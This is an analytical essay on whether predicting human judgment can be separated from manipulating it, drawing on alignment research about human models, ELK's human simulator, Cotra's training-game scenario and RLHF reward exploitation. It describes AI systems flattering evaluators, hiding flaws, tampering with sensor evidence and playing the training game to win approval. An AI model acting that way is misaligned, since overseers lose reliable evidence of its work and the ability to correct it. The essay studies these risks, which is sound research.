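# Whether accurate prediction of humans can be separated from the capacity to manipulate them

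## What predicting people and manipulating them mean

Some AI systems can predict how people will judge a piece of work they haven't seen yet. A developer might use such a prediction only to anticipate their judgment, or to find the version of the work they will accept. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a system can have the ability to predict people's judgments without the ability to find the version they will accept. The answer matters most where human approval determines what an AI system may do or what its training rewards.

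Suppose an AI system writes proposals to a research funder, and a panel of scientists approves or rejects each one. After thousands of decisions, the system's developers train a forecasting program on those proposals and decisions. The program estimates a proposal's chance of approval from its text. Its estimates are well calibrated, meaning that the panel approves about seven in ten of the proposals that score 0.7.

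The forecasting program is a predictor. It takes a situation, returns a forecast and does nothing else. Its learned model of the panel is a human model, meaning any representation, learned from data or built by hand, that forecasts what people will think, say, choose or approve. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, gives almost the same example, a highly accurate model of people's yes/no approval of described outcomes. The essay separates what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to evaluate things, such as approval, or what looks good to them in the time they have. It uses "human models" to mean models of these procedures. So the funder's program forecasts the panel's verdict. The training record gives evidence about whether the research is worth doing only through the panel's past verdicts.

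Now suppose the writing system produces a thousand drafts, runs each through the predictor and submits the draft x with the highest score p(x), the forecast chance of approval. This is search against a predictor, which means trying many inputs and keeping those with the forecast one wants. A planner does the same with actions, forecasting the result of each and picking the one that best serves a goal. The predictor is identical in all these uses. A clerk who sorts incoming proposals by score, so as to send the doubtful ones out for a longer review, runs the same program as a writer who revises until the score goes up. A person with a spreadsheet can also do the search, and so can a training process that repeatedly adjusts the writing system toward whatever scores well.

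The panel members are overseers, people who judge an AI system's output and whose judgment settles what the developers accept or reward. How far into the future training counts rewards also matters. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and numerical reward, favours the behaviour with the largest expected sum of present and future rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines myopic optimisation by dropping the future terms, so that only the immediate reward counts. A proposal writer trained this way gets credit only for its current proposal, so its training gives it no reason to add a remark that would make the panel easier to please next time.

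Myopia limits what training rewards, but not necessarily what a system has learned. Farquhar and colleagues allow that a myopic agent may be able to work out a long-range trick and still have no incentive to use it. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of recommender systems, which choose what a feed or a shop shows next. Many of them optimise one step at a time but score each step on a long-term measure, and their operators keep retraining them on the results. The effective horizon of such a system may be as long as that of the longest-term measure in its score.

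### Persuasion and manipulation

Suppose the search turns up two drafts that both score 0.9. One adds a pilot study and clearly states which result would refute the hypothesis. The other moves a failed pilot into an appendix that reviewers seldom open, and quotes the panel chair's work with admiration. Either draft may change the panel's decision. The neutral word for this is steering, which means changing what a person believes, chooses or approves toward a target, by fair means or unfair. Most people would call only the second draft manipulative.

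*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by the process of influence. It uses "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion has transparent goals, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, leaves the person room to reflect, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. Manipulation influences people's decisions "by deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason", for example by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. The definition is based on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed and colleagues, 2024), which divided persuasive AI into a rational and a manipulative kind.

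Akbulut and colleagues treat deception, which deliberately causes false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. Coercion is not manipulation, because it forcibly restricts a person's options. Nudging, which rearranges the setting of a choice, is not manipulation either. For example, a cafeteria manager might put the healthier food at eye level.

Under a process definition, a failed attempt at manipulation is still manipulation. If the panel finds the buried pilot and rejects the proposal, the writer has still tried to bypass the panel's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues call this process harm and distinguish it from outcome harm, which occurs only when the attempt changes a belief or an action to the person's detriment. They measured how often a model uses manipulative cues (its propensity) separately from how much people's beliefs or actions change afterwards (its efficacy), and found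 that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

Definitions of manipulation vary across the field. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) treats persuasion as a category that includes both rational persuasion and manipulation, while *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation and persuasion as overlapping but not equivalent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as influence toward a goal without the person's full awareness or understanding, but calls the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion "contentious" in practice.

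Philosophers also disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes the main accounts and their problem cases. Defining manipulation as hidden influence excludes guilt trips and nagging, which the target notices but most people call manipulative. Defining it as trickery, which gets someone to adopt a false belief or an unfitting emotion, makes peer pressure hard to include, since peer pressure need not trick anyone. An account based on pressure covers those cases but misses pure misdirection. If every non-rational influence counts, dressing well for an interview becomes manipulation. Shlomo Cohen concludes that the concept has no necessary and sufficient conditions, and that influences lie on a continuum without a clear boundary. In the example of the draft with the buried pilot, hiding the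 pilot is manipulative on both the hidden-influence and trickery accounts. The admiring quotation is harder to classify because the chair can see it.

The word "deliberately" is also hard to apply to AI systems. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort notions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They ascribe intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, but they report no consensus on how to establish this. On Michael Klenk's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manipulator need only be negligent, influencing others while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to them. A search that ranks drafts by p(x) alone comes close to this description, because it returns the highest-scoring draft whether or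 not it is honest, and nothing in p(x) rewards giving the panel good reasons as such.

Manipulation can be defined as steering that works by bypassing a person's capacity to reason rather than engaging it. This keeps the core of the process definition but leaves intent open, so one can apply the test to each proposal separately without first deciding whether the system that wrote it has intentions.

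### Three senses of separation

The question whether prediction can exist without manipulation runs together three questions, about knowledge, behaviour and detection.

The question about knowledge is whether a program that predicts people well must also hold the information needed to steer them. The funder's program may have learned that the panel favours well-known laboratories, which is little use to a writer who cannot change laboratory. It may also have learned that reviewers skip appendices, which a writer could exploit immediately. Both facts improve the forecast, so accuracy alone does not show which of them the program has learned. *Thoughts on Human Models* places human modelling "very close" to human manipulation in the space of possible designs, and part of this claim is about knowledge that can be used to steer people.

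Separation in behaviour concerns what a predictor does when no planner searches its predictions for ways to influence people. A program might hold every fact a manipulator could use and still only return undistorted forecasts. Carroll and colleagues make a related distinction between incentive and conduct. An incentive exists when some behaviour would raise the system's reward during training, but the system may never act on it because it lacks the data, training or capacity. Manipulative conduct can also occur without that incentive, since a language model can learn it by imitating its training text, even with no planner in its design. A forecast also influences the people who read it, whatever produced it.

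To detect manipulation, an outsider such as the funder has to tell a system that only predicts people from one that steers them. If the approval rate rises from 40 to 70 per cent in a year, the cause could be better research or better-aimed flattery. *Thoughts on Human Models* describes this difficulty as the loss of an independent audit. The more a system's output depends on information about the judge, the less the judge's approval counts as separate evidence that the output is good. The essay compares this to a student who prepares from past papers instead of the material, which makes the mark weaker evidence of what the student knows. Asking the panel whether it is being manipulated is also unreliable, because people may be mistaken about how a system influences them, as Carroll and colleagues point out, and the question itself may prompt a yes.

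Answering the question in one sense does not settle it in the others. A predictor that nobody consults does not influence anyone, whatever knowledge it contains. A writing system with almost no model of people could still steer the panel by submitting variants and keeping those that pass. And a system could be harmless in both knowledge and behaviour without outsiders being able to confirm it. Each argument and experiment in the following sections bears on one or more of knowledge, behaviour and detection, and is evidence only for the senses it addresses.

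### Why alignment research raises the stakes

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and AI systems now do some of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes how one model, Claude Sonnet 5, carried out the later stages of training on a version of another, Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored nearly as well as the production version on an alignment audit. The paper suggests forecasters of research outcomes as future work. Running an experiment can expose errors in a program's forecast of the result, but only reviewers can correct a program that forecasts what they will approve.

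Human models are hard to avoid in work on safe AI. *Thoughts on Human Models* observes that modelling humans is a basic part of several leading proposals, including debate between AI systems, recursive reward modelling and value learning, because each learns in some way from what people say or prefer. If a system that models human judgment always has the means to mislead it, then the systems built under all these proposals will have those means too.

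*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a situation close to the funder's case. It suggests that at a late stage of automation, human researchers would oversee AI agents much as a funding body oversees the people it funds, judging results and allocating resources. Many of the tasks they would have to judge lack clear criteria, such as deciding how much a test on one model reveals about the honesty of a more capable one, and human judgment on such tasks is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when training optimises research for human approval, the remaining errors concentrate among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if no agent is plotting to deceive. Later experiments would eventually expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment research an overly optimistic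 assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

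## The argument that a model of human judgment can be searched for ways to steer it

The case that prediction and steering are inseparable starts from a short argument about what anyone can do with an accurate predictor:

1. A predictor f(x) approximates the judgment a person would make of an input x, such as a proposal, a message or a plan.
2. Any procedure that can query f can run it on many inputs and keep the input x* with the highest forecast.
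3. If f is accurate at x*, the person who receives x* will make the judgment that the search was looking for.

Someone who already has an accurate model of a person's judgment therefore needs only a loop to steer that judgment. A programmer can write the loop in a few lines without including anything about people, because f already contains the information the search needs. The same loop can pursue targets other than approval. If f returns the chance that a reader will believe a claim after reading x, the loop finds the text most likely to make the reader believe it, whether the claim is true or false.

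A predictor lets a writer run the loop on f, where each query takes almost no time and the funder's panel never learns of it. The same search would be hopeless on the panel itself, because the panel reads slowly and would notice if the writer kept sending new drafts of the same proposal.

This argument shows only that the model can be used to steer people. To show that the search will find manipulation, it needs the further premise that some inputs the search can reach bypass the person's reasoning and score at least as high as the best honest ones. If honest work is the easiest way to get a high forecast, the search will return honest work. Much of the disagreement is about how often honest work is the easiest way.

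Developers of language models already run a version of this loop. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect people's choices between pairs of outputs, fit a reward model that predicts those choices, and adjust the language model until its outputs score well. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, describes how language models learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, producing responses that score highly but don't satisfy the people whose preferences it was meant to capture. She attributes this partly to averaging over people who disagree, and proposes learning each person's preferences separately. She lists psychological manipulation among the risks, but thinks safety constraints that apply to every user can keep it manageable. A personal reward model would predict one person's judgment, and any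 gain in its accuracy would make it more useful for finding outputs that steer that person.

### How accuracy and search combine

Suppose the panel marks proposals out of 100, and the writer has n drafts of the same proposal. Measured against the average draft, the drafts' true effects on the mark follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The forecasts are also normal and have a correlation of r with the true effects. A draft whose forecast lies z standard deviations above the average forecast then has an expected true effect of r × s × z. The writer submits the draft with the highest forecast. If E[max of n] stands for the average value of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, then

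expected gain = r × s × E[max of n].

With s = 2 points and n = 100, E[max of n] is about 2.51. A predictor with r = 0.5 gains the writer about 2.5 points, and one with r = 0.9 about 4.5 points. Other sizes of search, still with s = 2, give these gains:

| Drafts searched | E[max of n] | Gain at r = 0.1 | Gain at r = 0.5 | Gain at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
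| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 6.9 |

Accuracy and search multiply, so the writer gains nothing if the predictor is useless or nobody searches it. The gain is proportional to r, but E[max of n] grows very slowly with the number of drafts, so going from 100 drafts to 10,000 adds only about half as much again. A writer with the weaker predictor (r = 0.5) would need roughly 180,000 drafts to match what the better one (r = 0.9) achieves with 100. If the funder's staff improve the predictor for an innocent reason, such as sorting the incoming pile, they may help a later searcher more than a large computing budget would.

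The spread s matters as much as r. If the panel would give every draft nearly the same mark, even a perfect predictor can't find one that would score much higher than the rest. A thousand drafts that differ by only a few adjectives are also equivalent to far fewer than a thousand independent drafts.

Two of the assumptions favour the argument. The first is that r measures correlation with the effect of submitting a draft, which can be much lower than the correlation with the panel's past marks. The second is that the distributions are normal, so more search never hurts, but a real predictor may be least accurate on the strange inputs that a hard search finds. The forecast then keeps rising while the true mark stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization. The argument needs drafts that the predictor scores correctly, so a draft that gets a high forecast but a poor mark from the panel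 is a failed attempt at steering. Some of the exploitation that Gârbacea describes is of this kind.

The same arithmetic shows how much of a gain is real improvement. Suppose the mark is the sum of two independent parts, research quality and polish, which vary equally across drafts. If the predictor's errors don't favour either part, half of the expected gain comes from quality and half from polish. At r = 0.9 and n = 100, that is about 2.3 points each. A more accurate predictor raises both amounts but does not change their ratio. If polish accounts for 80 per cent of the variance, it also accounts for 80 per cent of the gain. Polish is also usually easier to vary, since rewriting an abstract takes an hour and a pilot study takes months.

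### The transit system and the independent audit

Kumar and Garrabrant built their 2019 case against human models on this mixture of quality and appearance. They imagine developers who have built an artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work, and want it to design the mass transit system for a new city. The developers aren't sure the system is safe, so they run it in isolation on data from an invented city, then on data from stranger invented cities to see whether it copes. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments. The developers then have to decide whether to run the system on the real city and build what it proposes.

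Kumar and Garrabrant say that how far developers should trust a transit design that looks good to them should depend heavily on whether the system that produced it models humans. If it does not, the design's looking good is fairly strong evidence that it is good. If it does, the design will be suited partly to moving passengers and partly to winning approval, and the developers should expect it to favor approval where the two conflict. They test the design with their own judgment and have no separate way to measure what they really want, so they would pass or reject it based on how good it looked, even where that differed from how well it served passengers.

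They put the same point in terms of probability. Of the designs a system might produce that look good, a larger share are good when the system's knowledge is mostly about transit than when it is mostly about what people like to see. This is the loss of an independent audit that the essay warns about. In the marking example, a writer who searched for quality alone would end up with drafts of average polish, and a high mark from the panel would be new evidence of quality. A writer who searched on forecast marks has already selected for a high mark, so receiving one adds little evidence of quality.

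Leaving out human models doesn't remove this problem entirely. When an audit finds a flawed design, the developers debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours systems whose flaws the audit misses. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this outer loop a weaker pressure than a system's own optimisation against a model of approval, which happens far more often. The formula supports this view, because a debugging team tries perhaps dozens of versions and has little idea which flaws it would miss.

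Their claim that human modelling lies close to manipulation comes from a separate argument about bugs. The first system that developers build may differ from the one they intended, through confusion or programming errors, so ideally every design near the intended one would be safe. A slightly faulty system with accurate models of people could use them to predict which mistakes its overseers will make, which loopholes they'll overlook and how they'll react to its actions. Errors in the goal are also more dangerous when the goal concerns people. A sign error that makes the system minimise what it should maximise would be worse for an objective about human preferences than for one about solving puzzles. Outsiders could also threaten what people value to extract concessions from a system whose goals include protecting it.

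The essay doesn't say how to measure distance between designs. The search argument suggests one measure, how much code has to change, since a few lines turn a forecasting program into a steering program. Many harmless things are close to harmful ones by that measure. The audit argument is stronger because it requires only selection for approval by a judge who can be wrong, and doesn't depend on a bug or a measure of distance.

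Kumar and Garrabrant say their arguments are not decisive, and they give several reasons why human models are hard to avoid. The task of designing a transit system contains information about people because the system is for them. Even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever set them. Without a system that understands what they want, developers would have to turn vague wishes into exact specifications, which usually leave out something that matters. A theorem prover with no human model may be safe, but it is unclear how its owner would use it to make the world better. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should probably decide early whether to model humans, since it is important to do it very well if it is a good idea and best not to do it at all if it is a bad one.

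### The human simulator

In a thought experiment from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and moving parts that protects a diamond. One learned model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch predicted videos and say which ones look good, and another model learns to predict their verdicts. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video would get a good verdict. For simplicity, they suggest picturing a brute-force search.

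Some sequences of actions keep the diamond safe, while others swap it for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, producing a video that looks just as good. The predicted verdict is equally favourable in both cases, so the search does not favour the actions that protect the diamond. This can happen without any part of the system wanting to deceive anyone. The further premise about manipulation holds here because tampering with the evidence is one of the available actions and may be easier than stopping a skilled thief.

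The obvious remedy is to question the predictor, because a model that correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, an extra output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Its trainers can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, so they train it on those and hope it also answers honestly in harder ones.

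Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and reports that. They agree on every training example because the people who labelled the examples understood them. If the search then finds a trick no person would spot, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is there. Any mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, which fits the training data better because it reproduces them.

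Here the trainers wanted a report about a diamond but may get a prediction of what people would believe about it, because human beliefs were the only labels they had. Searching for actions that satisfy such a reporter again means searching for actions that fool people.

Christiano and colleagues consider many repairs and find a way for each to fail. One repair is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to trick other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong. But one that imitates a tireless observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would get them right and still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict. A human simulator could earn this reward without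 answering honestly, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider.

These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues discard a method once they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. Experimenters have since begun to search models' internal activations for patterns that point to the truth even when the output is misleading, as in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023). The thought experiment establishes only that a perfect score on questions people can answer doesn't show whether a system reports the facts or predicts what people will believe.

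### Training that teaches the overseers' psychology

In the SmartVault, engineers build the predictor of human verdicts on purpose. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) describes how training could produce one that nobody planned. Her imaginary company, Magma, trains a single large model called Alex to do scientific research at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people, and then goes through reinforcement learning on many tasks, with much of the reward coming from human evaluators. Cotra assumes that this recipe works. She also assumes, without claiming it is true, that Magma pushes ahead as fast as it can and takes only basic precautions.

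She argues that Alex would know its evaluators well by the end of training. Each reward carries information about what people look for, what they don't understand and which biases affect them. Alex can read anything ever written about psychology and machine learning, and the evaluators would want it to understand its situation so that it can help them better. She compares Alex to a literature student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks, and expects Alex to know more than the student.

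Alex would then do best by what Cotra calls playing the training game: making its behaviour look as good as possible to the evaluators, and disregarding their intent where the two conflict. If the Catholic Church had trained such a system in the 1400s, it would have rewarded the system more for hiding or softening a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun than for stating it plainly. The two halves of the search argument, the model of the judges and the procedure that exploits it, arise together in one network here, so Magma can't keep one and delete the other as the funder could with a separate scoring program.

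*Appendices*, a companion piece to the essay, considers simple remedies and concludes that most of them change whom Alex has to model. Magma could have better-informed people grade how Alex treats less-informed ones, as if sixth-graders graded its honesty towards third-graders, ninth-graders graded its honesty towards sixth-graders, and so on. Alex would work out that this series of evaluators ends somewhere and behave as if the best ones Magma can hire were always watching. Using evaluators with many different outlooks might make Alex less sure what it could get away with, and Cotra grants that this could reduce manipulation. But Alex could pick up cues about who is judging, and some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone. Requiring Alex to justify its claims would help in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations are easy to produce and decisive. In policy or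 economics, it would reward the arguments people find most persuasive, which aren't reliably the most correct.

This argument rests on reasoning about incentives and has not been tested by experiment. Cotra thought in 2022 that experiments could show little, because the models of the time lacked the creativity and self-knowledge to play the training game. Her account is most convincing about what such a model would know, since its training data and feedback contain a lot of evidence about people. Whether the model would use that knowledge against its evaluators depends on how close training pushes it to maximizing reward. Some researchers think honesty may be simpler for a network to learn, or that a network that learns early to avoid tricks may keep avoiding them. Cotra doubts that either effect would last if training kept rewarding deception.

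### Whether outsiders can tell the difference

Garrabrant later changed his mind about what made modelling and manipulation close. In a recorded conversation in February 2021 with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, he said his main concern was now that people inspecting a system could not tell which of the two it was doing. He had previously been more concerned that a system might slip from one into the other, which he still thought could happen. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of work, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a very capable system that models its overseers to manipulate them from one that models them to help.

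This gives a new reason for leaving human models out of an AI system. If the system isn't supposed to think about people at all, developers can treat any sign that it does as a warning. Once they allow some of this thinking, they have to judge its purpose, which is much harder to determine from a network's internals.

Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as a system's work comes closer to manipulation, but he was more optimistic about oversight. He also disputed where human models come from, arguing that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task and much less on who supplies the feedback. A marketing system has to model people however its developers train it. A physics system could learn from human feedback and still learn little about humans, and some scientific work, such as predicting the shapes of proteins with DeepMind's AlphaFold, needs hardly any human model.

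Garrabrant replied that the kind of feedback matters too. A laboratory test can show whether a design works without asking anyone's opinion. If people also grade the reasoning behind the design, the system learns about those people. Shah accepted this and said he had started the conversation with a stronger claim. Using numbers he said he had invented, he guessed that grading the reasoning might multiply the information about humans in a physics system by ten and increase it by about one per cent in a marketing system.

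Shah still thought that giving up such feedback would sacrifice too much. Developers who reward only results don't control how a system reaches them, and it may learn to reason in ways that nobody can follow. Garrabrant agreed that this was a real but different danger, and wasn't sure which was worse. Both expected that trying to do without human models would probably fail. Garrabrant wanted some researchers to try anyway, since he had little faith in the alternatives, while Shah preferred to put the effort into oversight.

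Their exchange shifts the question from knowledge to whether researchers can detect a network's purposes. Garrabrant's revised claim would be much weaker if they found a reliable way to do so.

### Predicting which crimes get solved

One objection to the whole argument is that a model can predict human behaviour without being close to a tool for manipulating it. For example, a data scientist in a police department might want to stop detectives from spending months on cases that will never be solved. She could fit a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of a case's features into a probability, to predict which crimes the department will solve. The formula would model the behaviour of both criminals and detectives, but nobody would tell her to stop because it was dangerously close to a machine that could commit unsolvable crimes.

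The search argument technically applies to her formula, but the formula takes only a handful of coarse inputs, so there is little to search. A criminal could try every combination and keep the one with the lowest predicted chance of the crime being solved. If the inputs are the type of offence, the hour, the district and the presence of witnesses, the search would return something like a theft at night with nobody around, which thieves already know about. Some inputs, such as whether a witness comes forward, are outside the criminal's control, and the formula has no means of carrying anything out.

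The objection refutes the broad claim that any model of people is close to manipulation. But it doesn't apply to the funder's predictor, which scores free text that the writer fully controls and only has to submit. How close a predictor is to steering therefore depends on its accuracy, how rich its inputs are, and who can set them. If a predictor forecast approval from only the applicant's age and country, a writer would have almost nothing to change.

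Developers could build a capable system from modules and switch off the one that models people, but a system that reasons generally could rebuild it. To be useful, the system would still need a general ability to learn new skills, such as repairing a machine that nobody has invented yet, and it could use the same ability to learn how people behave. That knowledge would help it pursue almost any goal in the world, such as earning money. Shah raised a similar worry in the 2021 conversation. He thought a purely scientific system would be the safer choice at somewhat above human ability but the much more frightening one far beyond it, because a system seeking resources would have reason to study the people who control them.

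This counterargument threatens the plan of achieving safety by omission, but it doesn't rescue the claim about the crime formula, which has no general learning ability and no goal. To rebuild a human model, a system needs an ability to learn new skills, some evidence about people, and a goal that the knowledge would serve. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest limiting the evidence by training in computer-generated virtual worlds instead of on human text and video, but a system that does useful work will eventually encounter traces of people. Developers could instead work on the goal, using a detector that recognises when a system is considering manipulation and makes it abandon the thought. A detector that usually works seems feasible, though one that always works may not be, and any such detector has to draw the distinction that Garrabrant expected inspectors to miss.

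## Why an accurate forecast may still be a poor guide to influence

The search argument depends on the predictor being accurate at whatever input the search finds. A predictor can match its past records perfectly and still be wrong about that input. The records may show which inputs correlate with approval but not which cause it, and an extensive search can reach inputs unlike any in the records. Better predictors tend to reduce both problems, but not every kind of improvement helps.

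### Choosing between two messages

Suppose a campaign showed message A to 3,000 people and message B to 4,000, then asked each person whether they agreed with its proposal. Half of the 7,000 were already supporters. Staff sent A mostly to supporters and B mostly to opponents.

| | Saw A | Agreed | Saw B | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 2,700 | 2,295 (85%) | 800 | 720 (90%) |
| Opponents | 300 | 105 (35%) | 3,200 | 1,280 (40%) |
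| Everyone | 3,000 | 2,400 (80%) | 4,000 | 2,000 (50%) |

A forecaster given only the message each person saw should predict 80 per cent agreement after A and 50 per cent after B. Those forecasts fit the records perfectly, and they will also fit later groups if the staff keep choosing recipients in the same way. But B does five points better than A among both supporters and opponents. If the campaign showed A to all 7,000 people, 60 per cent would agree, and if it showed them all B, 65 per cent would. A planner that chose the message with the higher forecast would therefore pick A, the worse message, and get 60 per cent agreement instead of the predicted 80.

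Let x be the message, y agreement, and z whether the person is a supporter. The observational forecast, for people who happened to see x, is

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z | x), summed over z.

The interventional forecast, for what happens if someone shows x to everyone, is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z), summed over z.

The two formulas differ only in their weights. For message A, the first gives supporters a weight of 0.9, because nine in ten of the people who saw A were supporters, and the second gives them 0.5. The second formula is valid here only if support alone affected both which message people got and how they answered. If the staff recorded who was a supporter, a forecaster could use the second formula and choose B. If they didn't, another million records of the same kind would still give 80 and 50.

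In the funder's case, the size of this gap depends on what the panel sees. If the panel marks anonymous proposals and the predictor is given the same text, very little that shapes the text can affect the mark except through the text. If the panel also sees the applicants' names and the predictor doesn't, the text can act as a proxy for reputation. For example, if famous laboratories wrote in short, confident sentences, the predictor would forecast high marks for proposals written that way, but an unknown applicant who copied the style would gain nothing.

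### What observation leaves open

The campaign's problem is an instance of a general result. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) sorts questions about cause and effect into three layers, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl described as seeing, doing and imagining. An example of a question about seeing is what a symptom indicates about a disease. One about doing is whether a patient's headache will go away if they take an aspirin, and one about imagining is whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache.

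Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem shows that answers to all the questions in one layer almost never settle all the questions in the layer above. "Almost never" means that a complete causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models has zero chance of being an exception. Bareinboim and colleagues add that no amount of data or computing time makes up for the missing kind of information.

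Suppose the campaign's records list only the message each person saw and the answer each person gave. Three different histories could have produced the same records. The staff might have assigned the messages by coin toss, in which case A raises agreement by 30 points over B. The messages might have had no effect, with the staff sending A more often to people who had already decided to agree. Or the staff might have targeted supporters as in the table, in which case A is five points worse than B. A forecaster trained on these records can't determine which of the three happened.

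The theorem doesn't make it impossible in general to learn about causes from observation, as Bareinboim and colleagues say explicitly. Much of their work is about when observational data are enough, given some assumptions about the causal structure, such as that support is the only common cause.

A campaign can steer a crowd using only the second layer, the effects of interventions, because it needs to know which message wins more agreement, not whose mind it changed. Someone investigating the campaign may need the third layer, counterfactuals, to determine whether a particular person who agreed after message B would have refused without it. Even a perfectly run experiment doesn't generally answer that question, so manipulation of an individual is harder to establish than manipulation of a population.

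Language models that simulate human subjects have a version of the same problem. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) compared simulated shoppers with a real experiment on 40 products. Changing a price in the prompt also changed details that the prompt left unstated and that should have stayed fixed. For instance, a higher price might also raise the implied prices of competing products. The resulting demand estimates could be implausible. Spelling out the unstated details can help in principle, but it makes them artificially prominent in the simulated decision. Gui and Toubia got better results from every model they tested by describing the experimental design in the prompt, which made it clear that only the price had changed. Part of this causal gap therefore came from ambiguous questions, and users can close that part by asking more precise ones.

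The direct way to close the rest of the gap is to run an experiment. To detect a five-point difference between A and B four times out of five, the campaign would need to assign each message at random to about 1,500 people. A large website can do this easily, but a writer who faces one panel a few times a year cannot. Sometimes existing records contain enough accidental variation. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang) studies how to estimate the effect that a forecast has on its own outcome, as when a bank's estimate of credit risk sets a client's interest rate. If a fixed rule turns clients' features into forecasts, clients with the same features always get the same forecast, so the records contain no examples of how a different one would have affected them. Some randomness in the forecasts solves this problem. Using a few discrete grades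 for the forecasts can also solve it, because the grades jump at points where clients' circumstances change only gradually.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Another line of theory suggests that capable systems will learn about causes anyway. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent which keeps making good decisions across enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to get a payoff. They assume the following:

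- The environment consists of variables with finitely many values, linked by cause and effect, and includes every common cause. The agent need not observe them all.
- The agent makes one decision, which doesn't alter the parts of the environment that its payoff depends on. Forecasting fits this, since a private bet on how someone will answer a question doesn't change the answer.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
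- Someone tells the agent what has changed, and it must decide without retraining.
- Its expected payoff stays within a small amount δ of the best possible after any "local intervention" and any random mixture of them. A local intervention resets a variable by a rule that looks only at that variable's own value. The agent must cope with such changes to every variable, including hidden ones.

Under these assumptions, in almost all environments, someone who could query the agent's decisions could reconstruct the causes of everything that affects its payoff. The reconstruction is exact if δ is zero. For small δ, its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links.

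The reconstruction works by finding the point at which the agent switches its bet. Suppose a program bets on whether a random member of the public will agree with the campaign, and wins if it is right. A questioner tells it that with probability q everyone will see message A, and that otherwise some event will make everyone disagree. The chance of agreement is 0.6q, so a good program bets on agreement only if q is above about 0.83. With message B the chance is 0.65q, and the program switches at about 0.77. From these bets alone, the questioner can work out the program's interventional forecasts, which are 60 per cent agreement for message A and 65 per cent for message B.

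A forecaster of people that is robust in this sense therefore has the information needed to choose what to show them. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because deciding well under interventions requires second-layer knowledge, which the forecaster must have got from experiments, varied circumstances or correct built-in assumptions. A forecaster trained only on the campaign's records, without such assumptions, could not become this robust.

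Robustness to every local intervention is a very strong assumption, and no existing predictor of people comes close to meeting it. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have learned some causal facts, but they don't prove how many. Their assumption about the agent's decision also excludes steering, where the agent's action changes the person. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), an earlier version of that work, gives the example of a self-driving car whose choice of lane changes how other drivers behave.

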